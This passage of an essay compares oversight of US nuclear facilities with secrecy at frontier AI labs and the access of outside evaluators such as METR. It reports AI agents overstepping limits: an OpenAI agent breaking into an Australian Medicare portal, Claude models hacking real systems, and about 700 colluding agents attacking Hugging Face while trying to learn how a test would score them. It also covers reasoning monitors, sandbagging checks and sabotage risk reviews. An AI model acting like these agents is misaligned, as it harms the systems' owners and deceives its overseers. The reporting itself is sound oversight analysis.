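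They had very little experience to go on. McCullough, Mills and Teller, in *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, pointed out that there had been essentially no reactor accidents with serious consequences, so nobody had statistics from which to estimate the risk. The committee therefore relied on distance. Its rule of thumb was that nobody should live within

*R* = 0.01 × √*P* miles

of a reactor that produced *P* kilowatts of heat. A reactor of 30,000 kilowatts needed an empty circle with a radius of about 1.7 miles. A large modern power reactor produces about 3 million kilowatts and would need 17 miles. Partly because of the committee's caution, the Commission put a powerful test reactor in the Idaho desert instead of near Chicago.

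The committee and its successor, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), could only advise. In 1956, a group of power companies wanted to build an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, between Detroit and Toledo. The ACRS wrote that it did not have enough information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The Commission issued a construction permit anyway and refused to publish the letter. The public learned of the letter because Thomas Murray, the commissioner who had wanted nothing to interfere with the Nevada tests, told Congress.

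The letter concerned a civilian power plant, so the Commission had little military reason to hide it. In 1957 Congress required the ACRS to review every application for a power reactor and to make its reports public, except for classified passages. The Commission could still reject the advice, but people living nearby could now read it. The Lake Erie reactor did have an accident in 1966, when a loose piece of metal blocked its coolant and some of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

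### Three physicists and the warheads

A fire or crash can set off the ordinary explosive in a nuclear warhead. The blast may scatter plutonium, and in a badly designed warhead it might even start a nuclear explosion. In 1974 an executive at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, warned the Commission that many weapons carried by aircraft might not be safe in an accident. The Air Force nevertheless kept one of them, a short-range missile called the SRAM-A, on bombers ready for takeoff. In September 1980 one of these bombers caught fire in North Dakota and burned for about three hours, but a strong wind kept the flames away from the missiles.

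The laboratories' concerns became public in the spring of 1990, and the government took the missiles off the alert bombers. The House Armed Services Committee then asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to examine the safety of the whole arsenal. They had access to classified weapon designs, and in December the committee printed their unclassified report, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990).

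The panel found that new computer calculations showed a greater risk of accidental nuclear explosions than experts had believed, at least for some warheads. It recommended wider use of a type of explosive that is much harder to set off by accident, which only about a quarter of American warheads then contained. It also worried about the Navy's new Trident II missile, whose warheads sat around a rocket motor filled with propellant that could itself detonate. An extract in *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990) lists the removal of the SRAM-A among steps the government had already taken, so the removal cannot be credited to the panel.

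The end of the Cold War strongly influenced what happened next. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert and ordered the withdrawal of nuclear artillery shells, some of which had also worried the laboratories. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, written in 1995 by the Los Alamos Study Group, a critic of the weapons program, concluded that the panel's concerns had mostly been resolved, largely because the government had retired older weapons. But the Navy kept its newest Trident warhead, which still contains the more sensitive explosive. The panel had persuaded many people that the danger was real, but it could not make the Navy pay for a new design.

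### A board for the weapons plants

Nuclear weapons plants had largely regulated their own nuclear safety for four decades when a congressional investigation found in 1987 that conditions there endangered workers and neighbors. The Los Angeles Times' *Workers' Lives Imperiled, House Panel Says* reported that Representative Ron Wyden blamed the Reagan administration's weapons buildup for "a failed safety program". In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) to advise the Secretary of Energy, whose department had taken over the plants.

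The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board cannot fine anyone or shut down a plant. Under the law quoted in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), the Secretary of Energy remains both "operator and regulator". But the Board keeps resident inspectors at five sites, investigates complaints from workers and the public, and can publish formal recommendations, which the Secretary must publicly accept or reject.

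A 2009 recommendation concerned the building at Los Alamos where workers handle plutonium. The department's guideline for a serious accident was a dose of no more than 25 rem at the edge of the site. The Board pointed out that, by official calculations, an earthquake followed by a fire could cause a dose more than a hundred times higher. The department accepted the recommendation. Staff removed flammable material and stored plutonium in stronger containers, and engineers reinforced the building.

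The best argument for cleared reviewers is that outsiders cannot detect some hazards until something has gone wrong. Edward Martell could find plutonium in the soil near Denver because it had already escaped from Rocky Flats. At Los Alamos there had been no accident, so no soil sample could have revealed the danger. To find it, a reviewer had to see the safety calculations and know what was in the building.

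### The 2018 order

In May 2018 the Energy Department issued Order 140.1, which changed how its staff dealt with the Board. Energy Communities Alliance's *ECA publishes letter to DOE regarding new policy on DNFSB* (2018) lists the main changes. The department redefined "public health and safety" to cover only people outside a site's boundaries, which left out its own workers. It also restricted the Board's access to less hazardous facilities, draft documents and internal deliberations. A DNFSB staff analysis (2018) estimated the order could limit the Board's oversight to 29 percent of defense nuclear facilities.

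Department officials denied that they were changing their approach to safety. But Board staff testified in August 2018 that they had already struggled to get information about Los Alamos, including material on a worker's complaint (Insurance Journal, 2018). The following spring, one site turned Board staff away from meetings twice in a row, which Board member Joyce Connery called a "140 roadblock" (Leone, 2019, *DNFSB Locked Out of Meetings at Nuke Sites After DOE Order*).

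The law already required the department to give the Board prompt access to what it needed. In the defense authorization act for 2020, Congress limited the Secretary's grounds for refusing. The Secretary may deny access to a person who lacks the right clearance or does not need the access for their duties, which is essentially the old need-to-know rule. But the Board decides what information its work requires. Congress also made clear that the Board may see drafts and internal deliberations but may not publish them.

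The department replaced the order in June 2020. Congressional investigators at GAO later found that parts of the original were inconsistent with the law, according to HSToday. Congress's fix worked for a while. The two agencies signed an agreement on access in 2022, and Exchange Monitor, a trade publication, reported that the department had refused no requests in 2021 or the first half of 2022.

### One member and eight refusals

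The Board is supposed to have five members, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, with no more than three from one party. It needs three for a quorum. In January 2025 it had only two, and Thomas Summers left that October when his term ended, leaving only Patricia Lee (Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). Summers could not stay until a successor arrived because the 2020 act that strengthened the Board's access also barred most members from serving past their terms (GAO (2025), in *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*).

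After a year without a quorum, the Board lost its power to make formal recommendations. Senior staff could still require reports from the department because Summers had delegated some lesser powers to them. According to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*, as of July 2026 President Trump had announced no plans to nominate anyone, although the White House had requested more money for the agency than Congress gave it the year before.

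Access then got worse in March 2026, when two senior Energy Department officials sent a memo to the department's site managers. The DNFSB (2026) attached the memo to a letter of protest in April. The officials told staff to withhold drafts and internal deliberations, and to refer any request that might exceed the Board's authority to headquarters before answering it. They argued that the Board only advises, that much of what happens at these sites is neither nuclear nor military, and that the law excludes the safety of atomic weapons from the Board's functions. They have a point about the exclusion, since Congress did not want the Board to review weapon designs. But the next sentence of the law, which the officials left out, gives the Board access to any information on atomic weapons that it needs for its work.

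In July the DNFSB (2026) told Congress that its problems with access were the worst in its history and listed eight explicit refusals. Officials had stopped sending it weekly reports from Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant where Segrè once looked for dangerous accumulations of uranium, and had shut its staff out of a regular call on safety across the weapons sites. The department had missed the deadline for an annual report on preventing accidental chain reactions. At Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons, the Board had wanted to check the electrical testers, because a stray current could be dangerous near a nuclear explosive. Its staff asked for 33 documents, but officials paused cooperation while they considered whether the Board had jurisdiction, and the Board could not carry out the review.

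Sosson, who had signed the March memo, noted in his April overview that the department typically gives the Board more than 3,000 documents a year. Those documents do not help with a review that depends on the 33 the Board did not get.

The disagreement has continued. In late November, Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the Board had complained that it could not get unredacted reports and schedules of very hazardous work at the Nevada site.

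### The five points compared

| | Who appoints it? | What may it see? | Can it compel access? | What may it publish? | Must anyone respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reactor Safeguard Committee** (1947–53) | The Atomic Energy Commission | Secret reactor plans that the Commission referred to it | No | Only what the Commission allowed | No |
| **ACRS** (under the 1957 law) | The agency that licenses reactors | License applications, including classified parts | Indirectly, because applications need its review | Its reports on applications, except classified passages | The agency must consider the report but may reject it |
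| **Drell panel** (1990) | A committee of Congress | Classified weapon designs and safety studies | Not itself, but Congress could demand records | An unclassified report | No |
| **DNFSB** (since 1988) | The President, with the Senate's consent | Whatever it considers necessary for its work | Yes by law, but in 2026 the department refused | Recommendations and unclassified reports, but not drafts or deliberations | Yes, the Secretary must answer recommendations publicly |

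The Board has the strongest formal position. Congress gave it the power to issue subpoenas, but in 2026 it relied on letters to the Secretary and reports to Congress. The Drell panel had almost no formal powers, yet it got the information it needed because the committee that appointed it also helped decide the Pentagon's budget.

### Who has a clearance, and who can take it away?

Few people know enough about warheads or plutonium plants to review them, and most of those who do learned by working in the weapons program. Teller was a bomb designer. Foster had run Livermore, one of the two laboratories that design American warheads. According to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*, Lee spent two decades in leadership roles at the Savannah River National Laboratory, which serves another weapons site. Such people may share the program's assumptions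 or hesitate to criticize former colleagues. But Foster's signature probably made the 1990 report harder to dismiss, because nobody could call him an opponent of nuclear weapons.

The government can also take a clearance away. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked J. Robert Oppenheimer's clearance. He had led its main scientific advisory committee and had opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Teller testified against him. The Commission cited his past associations and his character, but other advisers could see that an unpopular opinion might be used as evidence in a security hearing.

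Even if reviewers are independent, the public has to take some of their conclusions on trust. Anyone could follow the Drell panel's argument that it is unwise to put sensitive explosive next to a rocket motor, but only people with clearances could check the computer calculations. The Board's public reports reduce this problem because they often describe particular incidents. For example, Horwath (2026) could tell readers in New Mexico about a June fire in a glove box, a sealed box where workers handle plutonium, in *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos*. The Board called it the fourth preventable glove box fire since 2023, and most of the boxes lacked the required automatic fire suppression.

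Exchange Monitor reported that the Board stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports in July 2026 while it worked with the department on a "document sensitivity review". Some passages may well have been sensitive, but until the Board resumes posting the reports, residents can't see routine findings that it doesn't raise separately with Congress.

### Secrecy or lack of power?

Secrecy was to blame in 1956, when the Commission hid the letter about the Lake Erie reactor, and it is at least partly to blame for the missing inspectors' reports. It also prolonged the danger from the SRAM-A. Specialists with clearances had warned about such weapons for years, but they lacked the authority to take them off the bombers. Because the details were classified, they also could not appeal to voters near the airfields. The government acted within weeks once newspapers had the story.

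Most of the Board's troubles come from its lack of power. The Secretary has rejected recommendations that he fully understood, including one on protecting workers at the Savannah River tritium plant, and the Board could not overrule him. Secrecy does not explain its four empty seats either. In the eight refusals of 2026, officials said that documents were drafts, that meetings were internal, or that the subject was outside the Board's mission. They did not say that the Board's staff lacked clearances or might reveal how to build a weapon.

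According to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2018), Connery told a hearing in 2018 that the Board's effectiveness was "only as good as the department response to our advice". Department officials had suggested that the Board could raise concerns less formally, but members replied that the public might then never hear of those concerns. If an operator ignores a cleared reviewer's advice, the reviewer still needs outsiders who can read enough of that advice to complain. The Board exists partly because outsiders did complain. Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026) credits the reforms of the late 1980s to pressure from citizens and workers, along with revelations about unsafe plants.

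## What do frontier AI labs keep confidential, and from whom?

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is legally entitled to the documents it requests, but outsiders who want to check a frontier AI lab mostly depend on what the company decides to publish. Labs are private businesses and cannot classify information, so they keep secrets by restricting which staff can open which files and having employees sign confidentiality agreements. An employee who breaks one usually risks dismissal or a lawsuit, though stealing trade secrets can also be a crime.

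### Weights and recipes

Labs guard their model weights most closely, because anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers and train away its safeguards. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said it wanted to make the weights harder to steal and could no longer rule out that its newest model would help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report has a section on the main controls protecting the weights.

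A company can also release its model weights and say little about hazards. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, lets anyone download its models but had published no safety framework by the time of the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. Outside experts graded nine AI companies for the index, and Anthropic, which does not release its weights, got the best grade for sharing information.

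Labs used to publish far more about how they trained their models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the mix of text it had learned from. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the size, data, computing power and training method, citing both the "competitive landscape" and the "safety implications" of such models. Labs' disclosures are now often very general. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic gets its data from web crawling, its own products, licenses, human annotators and model-generated text. That list covers nearly every way of getting data, so it doesn't help a reviewer find out where a model picked up a dangerous skill.

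### Hidden reasoning

Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI released its first such model, o1, in September 2024 and showed users only a summary of this reasoning. One reason it gave was competitive advantage. Another was that it wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble. Monitoring works best if nobody trains the model to make its reasoning presentable, and OpenAI did not want to show customers the raw text. Anthropic also shows summaries by default. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the company's report, Anthropic describes this as a defense against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's output.

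The summaries make it harder for customers to investigate a failure. Suppose an agent deletes a company's files and the summary records only that it removed temporary data. The full reasoning might show whether the agent had identified the files as important, but only the lab can read it.

Outsiders also need to know how a lab treated a model's reasoning during training. If the lab grades the reasoning, the model may learn to leave out whatever would lower its score, which makes the reasoning less useful as a warning. Anthropic admitted in August 2026 that it had exposed its models' reasoning to this kind of pressure. It could release this hazard information without publishing the training method itself.

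### Model 2

Anthropic also disclosed in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that its best model, which it called "Model 2", was unreleased. As of July 15, Model 2 was better than Mythos 5 in some areas, worse in others, and "overall slightly more capable", according to a passage quoted in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners because of its capabilities, so the public could not use that model either.

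Staff used both models "heavily" for coding, as agents and to generate data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggested that Anthropic might have held Model 2 back because it was too specialized for customers, too dangerous, or too useful to rivals. These are guesses, but the published scores fit the first fairly well. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5, but was only slightly ahead on a broader index of capabilities.

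A model can be dangerous when used inside a lab, even if it is never released to customers. If it writes the lab's code and generates its training data, it could introduce flaws into later models, and outsiders could not detect them. In a report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. However, it was less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2's abilities, because its most concrete tests no longer measured improvements. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest, could have requested an external review of the report but had not. Anthropic let the evaluator METR review one section, on terms that allowed the company to veto publication.

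### The Medicare portal

Labs also decide when to tell people that a model has done something wrong. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

The agent was internal, lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, and was assigned to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then turned to the Medicare portal, found a way to run its own commands on the server, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by August 12, after reviewing "billions" of past runs. On September 10 it emailed an address that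 Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for tips from the public.

The agency got its first notice 83 days after the break-in. OpenAI may not have known about the break-in for the first 54 of those days, which would be a failure of monitoring rather than candor, but it did know for the last 29. Government staff then took a day and a half to notice OpenAI's email, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

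OpenAI had a good reason not to make the flaw public before it was fixed, but that was no reason to keep it from the agency, the only organization that could fix it. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. But until September, nobody in Australia could check that, and anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

Anthropic was quicker to disclose some of its own incidents, but its disclosures were also incomplete. On July 30 it reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three cases, after a mistake in setting up a test gave them access to the internet (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*). Greg Casar, a Texas congressman, asked for details. In a follow-up letter, he listed questions that the company had not fully answered, such as what period its review of 141,006 test runs covered, what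 the models' reasoning showed, and how one model had tried to obtain money. He also asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that there had been only three incidents, and by September 9 the company had disclosed a fourth.

### What Anthropic redacts

Anthropic's risk reports are long and often frank, but the public versions omit some text. Anthropic explained in an April 2026 report on its Mythos Preview model that it removes text that might increase the risk of misuse or is commercially sensitive. In the February report, even the title of one appendix is missing from the table of contents. Some outsiders do see the full text, including METR, which read five passages of the February report that the public could not.

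The first reason is easy to defend if a passage describes, say, how to get around a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. The second is much broader, because nearly anything about how a lab works could interest a competitor, including which activities the lab fails to monitor. The August report has a section on what the company may redact, but readers still have to trust the company to apply its rules fairly.

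Anthropic's August report suggests that the company does not cut everything embarrassing from what it publishes. The report disclosed that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons had not covered some of the company's traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described this as the most serious disclosure in the document. No outsider could have discovered the gap. Anthropic disclosed it about four months after closing it, when a description was of little use to an attacker.

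### Who may know inside the lab

Labs keep some secrets from their own staff. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting", which limits who may learn about new algorithms and products. During the development of o1, code-named Strawberry, employees had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared office space. OpenAI also kept some technology on computers with no outside connection and required fingerprint scans for some rooms. The newspaper's sources said that OpenAI had tightened security after DeepSeek released a powerful model in January 2025. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models.

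OpenAI's rules are a milder form of compartmentalization than Groves's, since everyone at the company knows what it makes. The report relies on unnamed sources and does not show that the rules caused anyone to miss a hazard, as compartmentalization did at Oak Ridge.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI also tried to control what people said after they left. In May of that year, Vox reported that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for many were worth far more than their savings. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign and said he had expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

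Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to cancel people's shares, and that the company had never carried it out. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from their promise not to criticize the company. In an open letter that June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked labs to let staff raise concerns about risk with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets. Later that year, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns.

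Former OpenAI employees can say much more than they could in early 2024, but they still must not disclose confidential information. A former researcher can say she thinks the company is reckless but may be unable to reveal the test result that convinced her. Not every company has loosened its restrictions as much. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute criticized Meta for enforcing an agreement not to disparage the company.

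### Four kinds of reasons

The reasons for all this secrecy fall into four groups, and labs often give more than one for the same secret.

Fear of misuse is the most convincing reason for withholding weights, limiting access to Mythos 5, and removing details about biological weapons. It does little to justify hiding how often a model misbehaves or how long a filter was off.

Labs protect weights, algorithms and chains of thought partly to prevent theft by rivals or states. This overlaps with preventing misuse, because a thief could remove a model's safeguards, and with protecting commercial advantage, because a company that distills a model may only want a cheaper product. Commercial advantage alone explains much of the silence about training methods. Labs are open about this commercial motive, which is normal for a business, but secrecy for this reason does not protect the public.

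Fear of lawsuits is the hardest motive for secrecy to document because labs seldom mention it. Authors and publishers have sued several labs for training on copyrighted work, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. A lab that published a full list of its training data, or a detailed account of an incident, might help future plaintiffs. Atomic Energy Commission officials put their fear of lawsuits in writing in 1947, and historians could read it decades later, but the same motive at AI labs is mostly inferred from their incentives.

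Anthropic's explanation for Model 2 fits none of these groups. Companies build many things they never sell, and a lab that keeps a model for its own use isn't necessarily hiding it.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now require companies to publish some documents and send others to officials in confidence.

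| | What officials receive | What the public sees | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** (California) | Reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model at release, with redactions; yearly anonymized summaries of incidents from 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
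| **RAISE Act** (New York) | Reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours | A safety framework and reports on models | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| **EU code of practice** | A full safety framework and model reports; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Summaries of the framework and reports, where needed to manage the risk | Voluntary, but a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, whose rules for these models became enforceable in August 2026 |

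California and New York exempt AI companies' incident reports from their public records laws, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes for New York. A regulator can therefore learn of an accident within three days while the people it affected learn nothing from the state. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report more fully, and it keeps unrepaired flaws out of the news, but neither benefit requires permanent secrecy.

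SB 53 also requires labs to report on internal deployment, but only confidentially. Labs must publish a report on a model when they release it to others, so Anthropic would not have had to publish one for Model 2. It would have had to send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using the model internally.

Both states define critical safety incidents narrowly, and losing control of a model generally counts only if it causes death or injury. California's SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 (Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The Medicare break-in apparently hurt nobody either, so it probably would not have qualified. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho that the narrow coverage was a mistake. In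 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had earlier opposed (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). These fines are small for companies with revenues above $500 million, the threshold for the law's strictest duties. The state's new AI office may struggle to examine what it receives, since it made its first full-time hire only in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) proposes that the office pass confidential reports to other states through a secure system that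 financial regulators already use. Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports disclosure laws like these because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules, and disclosure at least holds companies to their own promises.

The federal government has instead used export controls. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, directed Anthropic to suspend its public model Fable 5 within days of its release. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. Anthropic has since been able to offer a newer version of Fable to the public. Export controls restrict who may use a model but do not require anyone to explain the danger to the public.

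### Protection for insiders

A lab's employees are often the only people who can tell whether its public reports are accurate. California's SB 53 forbids labs from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can investigate it. It also bars contracts that would prevent such reports, but it does not protect employees who go to the press. The largest labs must also give these employees a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

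California's AI law also protects fewer people than its supporters had wanted. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The final law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, while earlier drafts had included contractors and unpaid advisers. An engineer on another team who discovers the same danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking, and much of what could go wrong at a lab may be legal.

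## What can outside evaluators of AI labs see, and what may they publish?

AI labs show some unreleased work to third-party evaluators as well as to their own employees. These evaluators are outside organizations that test the labs' models or examine their safety practices. Most evaluators come by invitation, so the lab can decide what they look at and usually has some say over what they publish.

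### Testing a model before its release

In the most common arrangement, an evaluator tests a new model shortly before its public release. The lab provides an access key, with which the evaluator can send tasks to the model but not copy its weights. The evaluator signs a confidentiality agreement and sends the lab the test results. The lab usually publishes some of them in a document that accompanies the model.

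The time outside evaluators get to test a model has ranged from days to months. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had recently been given only days with OpenAI's new models, while one person who tested GPT-4 had six months. METR, a nonprofit, had three weeks with early versions of OpenAI's o3 that spring. Short tests tend to make a model look safer than it is, because testers often need several attempts to find the instructions and tools that bring out its full abilities.

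Testers also need to see more than a model's answers, because a failed task may not show whether the model lacked the ability or held back. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it let METR examine the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of this reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's public account, because it drew on sensitive information.

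Anthropic gives evaluators who measure a model's hacking ability a version with reduced safeguards. Otherwise the model's filters would block many of the tasks, and the score would reflect the filters rather than what the model can do.

Government testers can get access to models earlier. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company's work with the American and British AI testing institutes grew from consultations into access at various stages of a model's development. These institutes know more than most private evaluators about intelligence analysis and cyberattacks, but their work with Anthropic is also voluntary.

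Testing models before release would not have covered Anthropic's unreleased Model 2, and it does not show how well a lab monitors the agents that write its code. To judge these risks, an evaluator has to examine the lab as well as the model. METR began to do this in 2025, when it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the full and redacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public.

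### Four sets of terms

METR published four larger pieces of work in 2026, and the terms differed each time.

In May, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot study of whether the AI agents they used internally might run without permission.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which appeared in August, covers the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated although OpenAI meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI's test would score them.

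In October METR reviewed the section on misalignment in Anthropic's August risk report. Its best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out in November. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

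| | Who set the scope? | What did METR see? | What could the lab remove? | What could readers check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Four labs** (May) | METR ran a common exercise, and the labs chose to take part | Information on the labs' internal agents from February 16 to March 16 | Non-public information | METR's argument, with a statement that the labs made no important cuts beyond those it noted |
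| **OpenAI and Hugging Face** (August) | OpenAI set the dates | About 1,300 full records of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files, over six days on site | Any non-public information | Thirty excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, plus METR's paraphrases and counts |
| **Misalignment at Anthropic** (October) | Anthropic's own report, of which METR reviewed one section | Examples that Anthropic left out of its public report | Everything, because it could veto publication, but it redacted nothing | METR's whole review, but not the withheld examples |
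| **Research speed at Anthropic** (November) | METR chose its methods, but Anthropic could decline requests | Internal scores, computing and staffing data, and about fifteen interviews, over eleven weeks | Any non-public information | Trends in benchmark scores, but not most of the evidence METR found most informative |

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI limited the August investigation to the period from June 26 through July 13, which excluded a later incident in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigation also did not cover the company's response, including whether OpenAI had investigated properly or planned the right repairs. But OpenAI gave the researchers access while its own staff were still working out what had happened, which METR considered very valuable.

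The researchers had planned to spend two days on site. After they raised questions in their first report about how OpenAI had put together the data, the company invited them back for two more days. They noted gaps in the records in their second report, so OpenAI invited them a third time and provided a more complete set. They learned only on this third visit that a word they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name. If they had stopped after two days, they would probably have published that mistake.

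Six days was too little time for the researchers to read the more than one thousand extremely long records, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They also knew that a small part of the activity was missing from the data. They reached their own conclusions but relied on OpenAI to select the evidence.

The researchers' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases so that readers could tell them from quotations. Seventy more short passages would be far too few for a rival to train a model by distillation, though they might have contained hints about how OpenAI trains its agents.

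METR opens such reports with a *redaction summary*, a statement of whether the lab removed anything important that the text does not mention. In May and August, METR reported that the lab had not. Readers must take METR's word for this, but they know more than readers of an ordinary redacted document, who cannot tell whether a missing passage matters.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to the November redaction summary, Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Some of the cuts were hard to describe without revealing the removed information. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

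According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the project from August 12 to October 29. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. They did get internal scores for models the public had never used. They also learned when most employees could first use each model, which let them place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

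Readers can examine part of METR's case. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, the score rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Possible explanations include that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, and that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

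These figures alone would not justify much confidence in "about twice as fast". METR also relied on the hidden evidence, and it acknowledged that readers had to trust its judgment "much more than would be ideal" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. This is a serious loss, because readers who doubt that the acceleration will continue would want to check that analysis first.

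Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said that the details were commercially sensitive. Safety and commercial motives are both plausible, and they are difficult to separate here. If the danger is that AI research will speed up beyond anyone's control, then telling every lab how to speed it up would increase the danger, and Anthropic would also lose its lead.

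Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report, though he would have preferred fewer. He also supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the evidence without publishing it.

### The difference between 1.97 and 2

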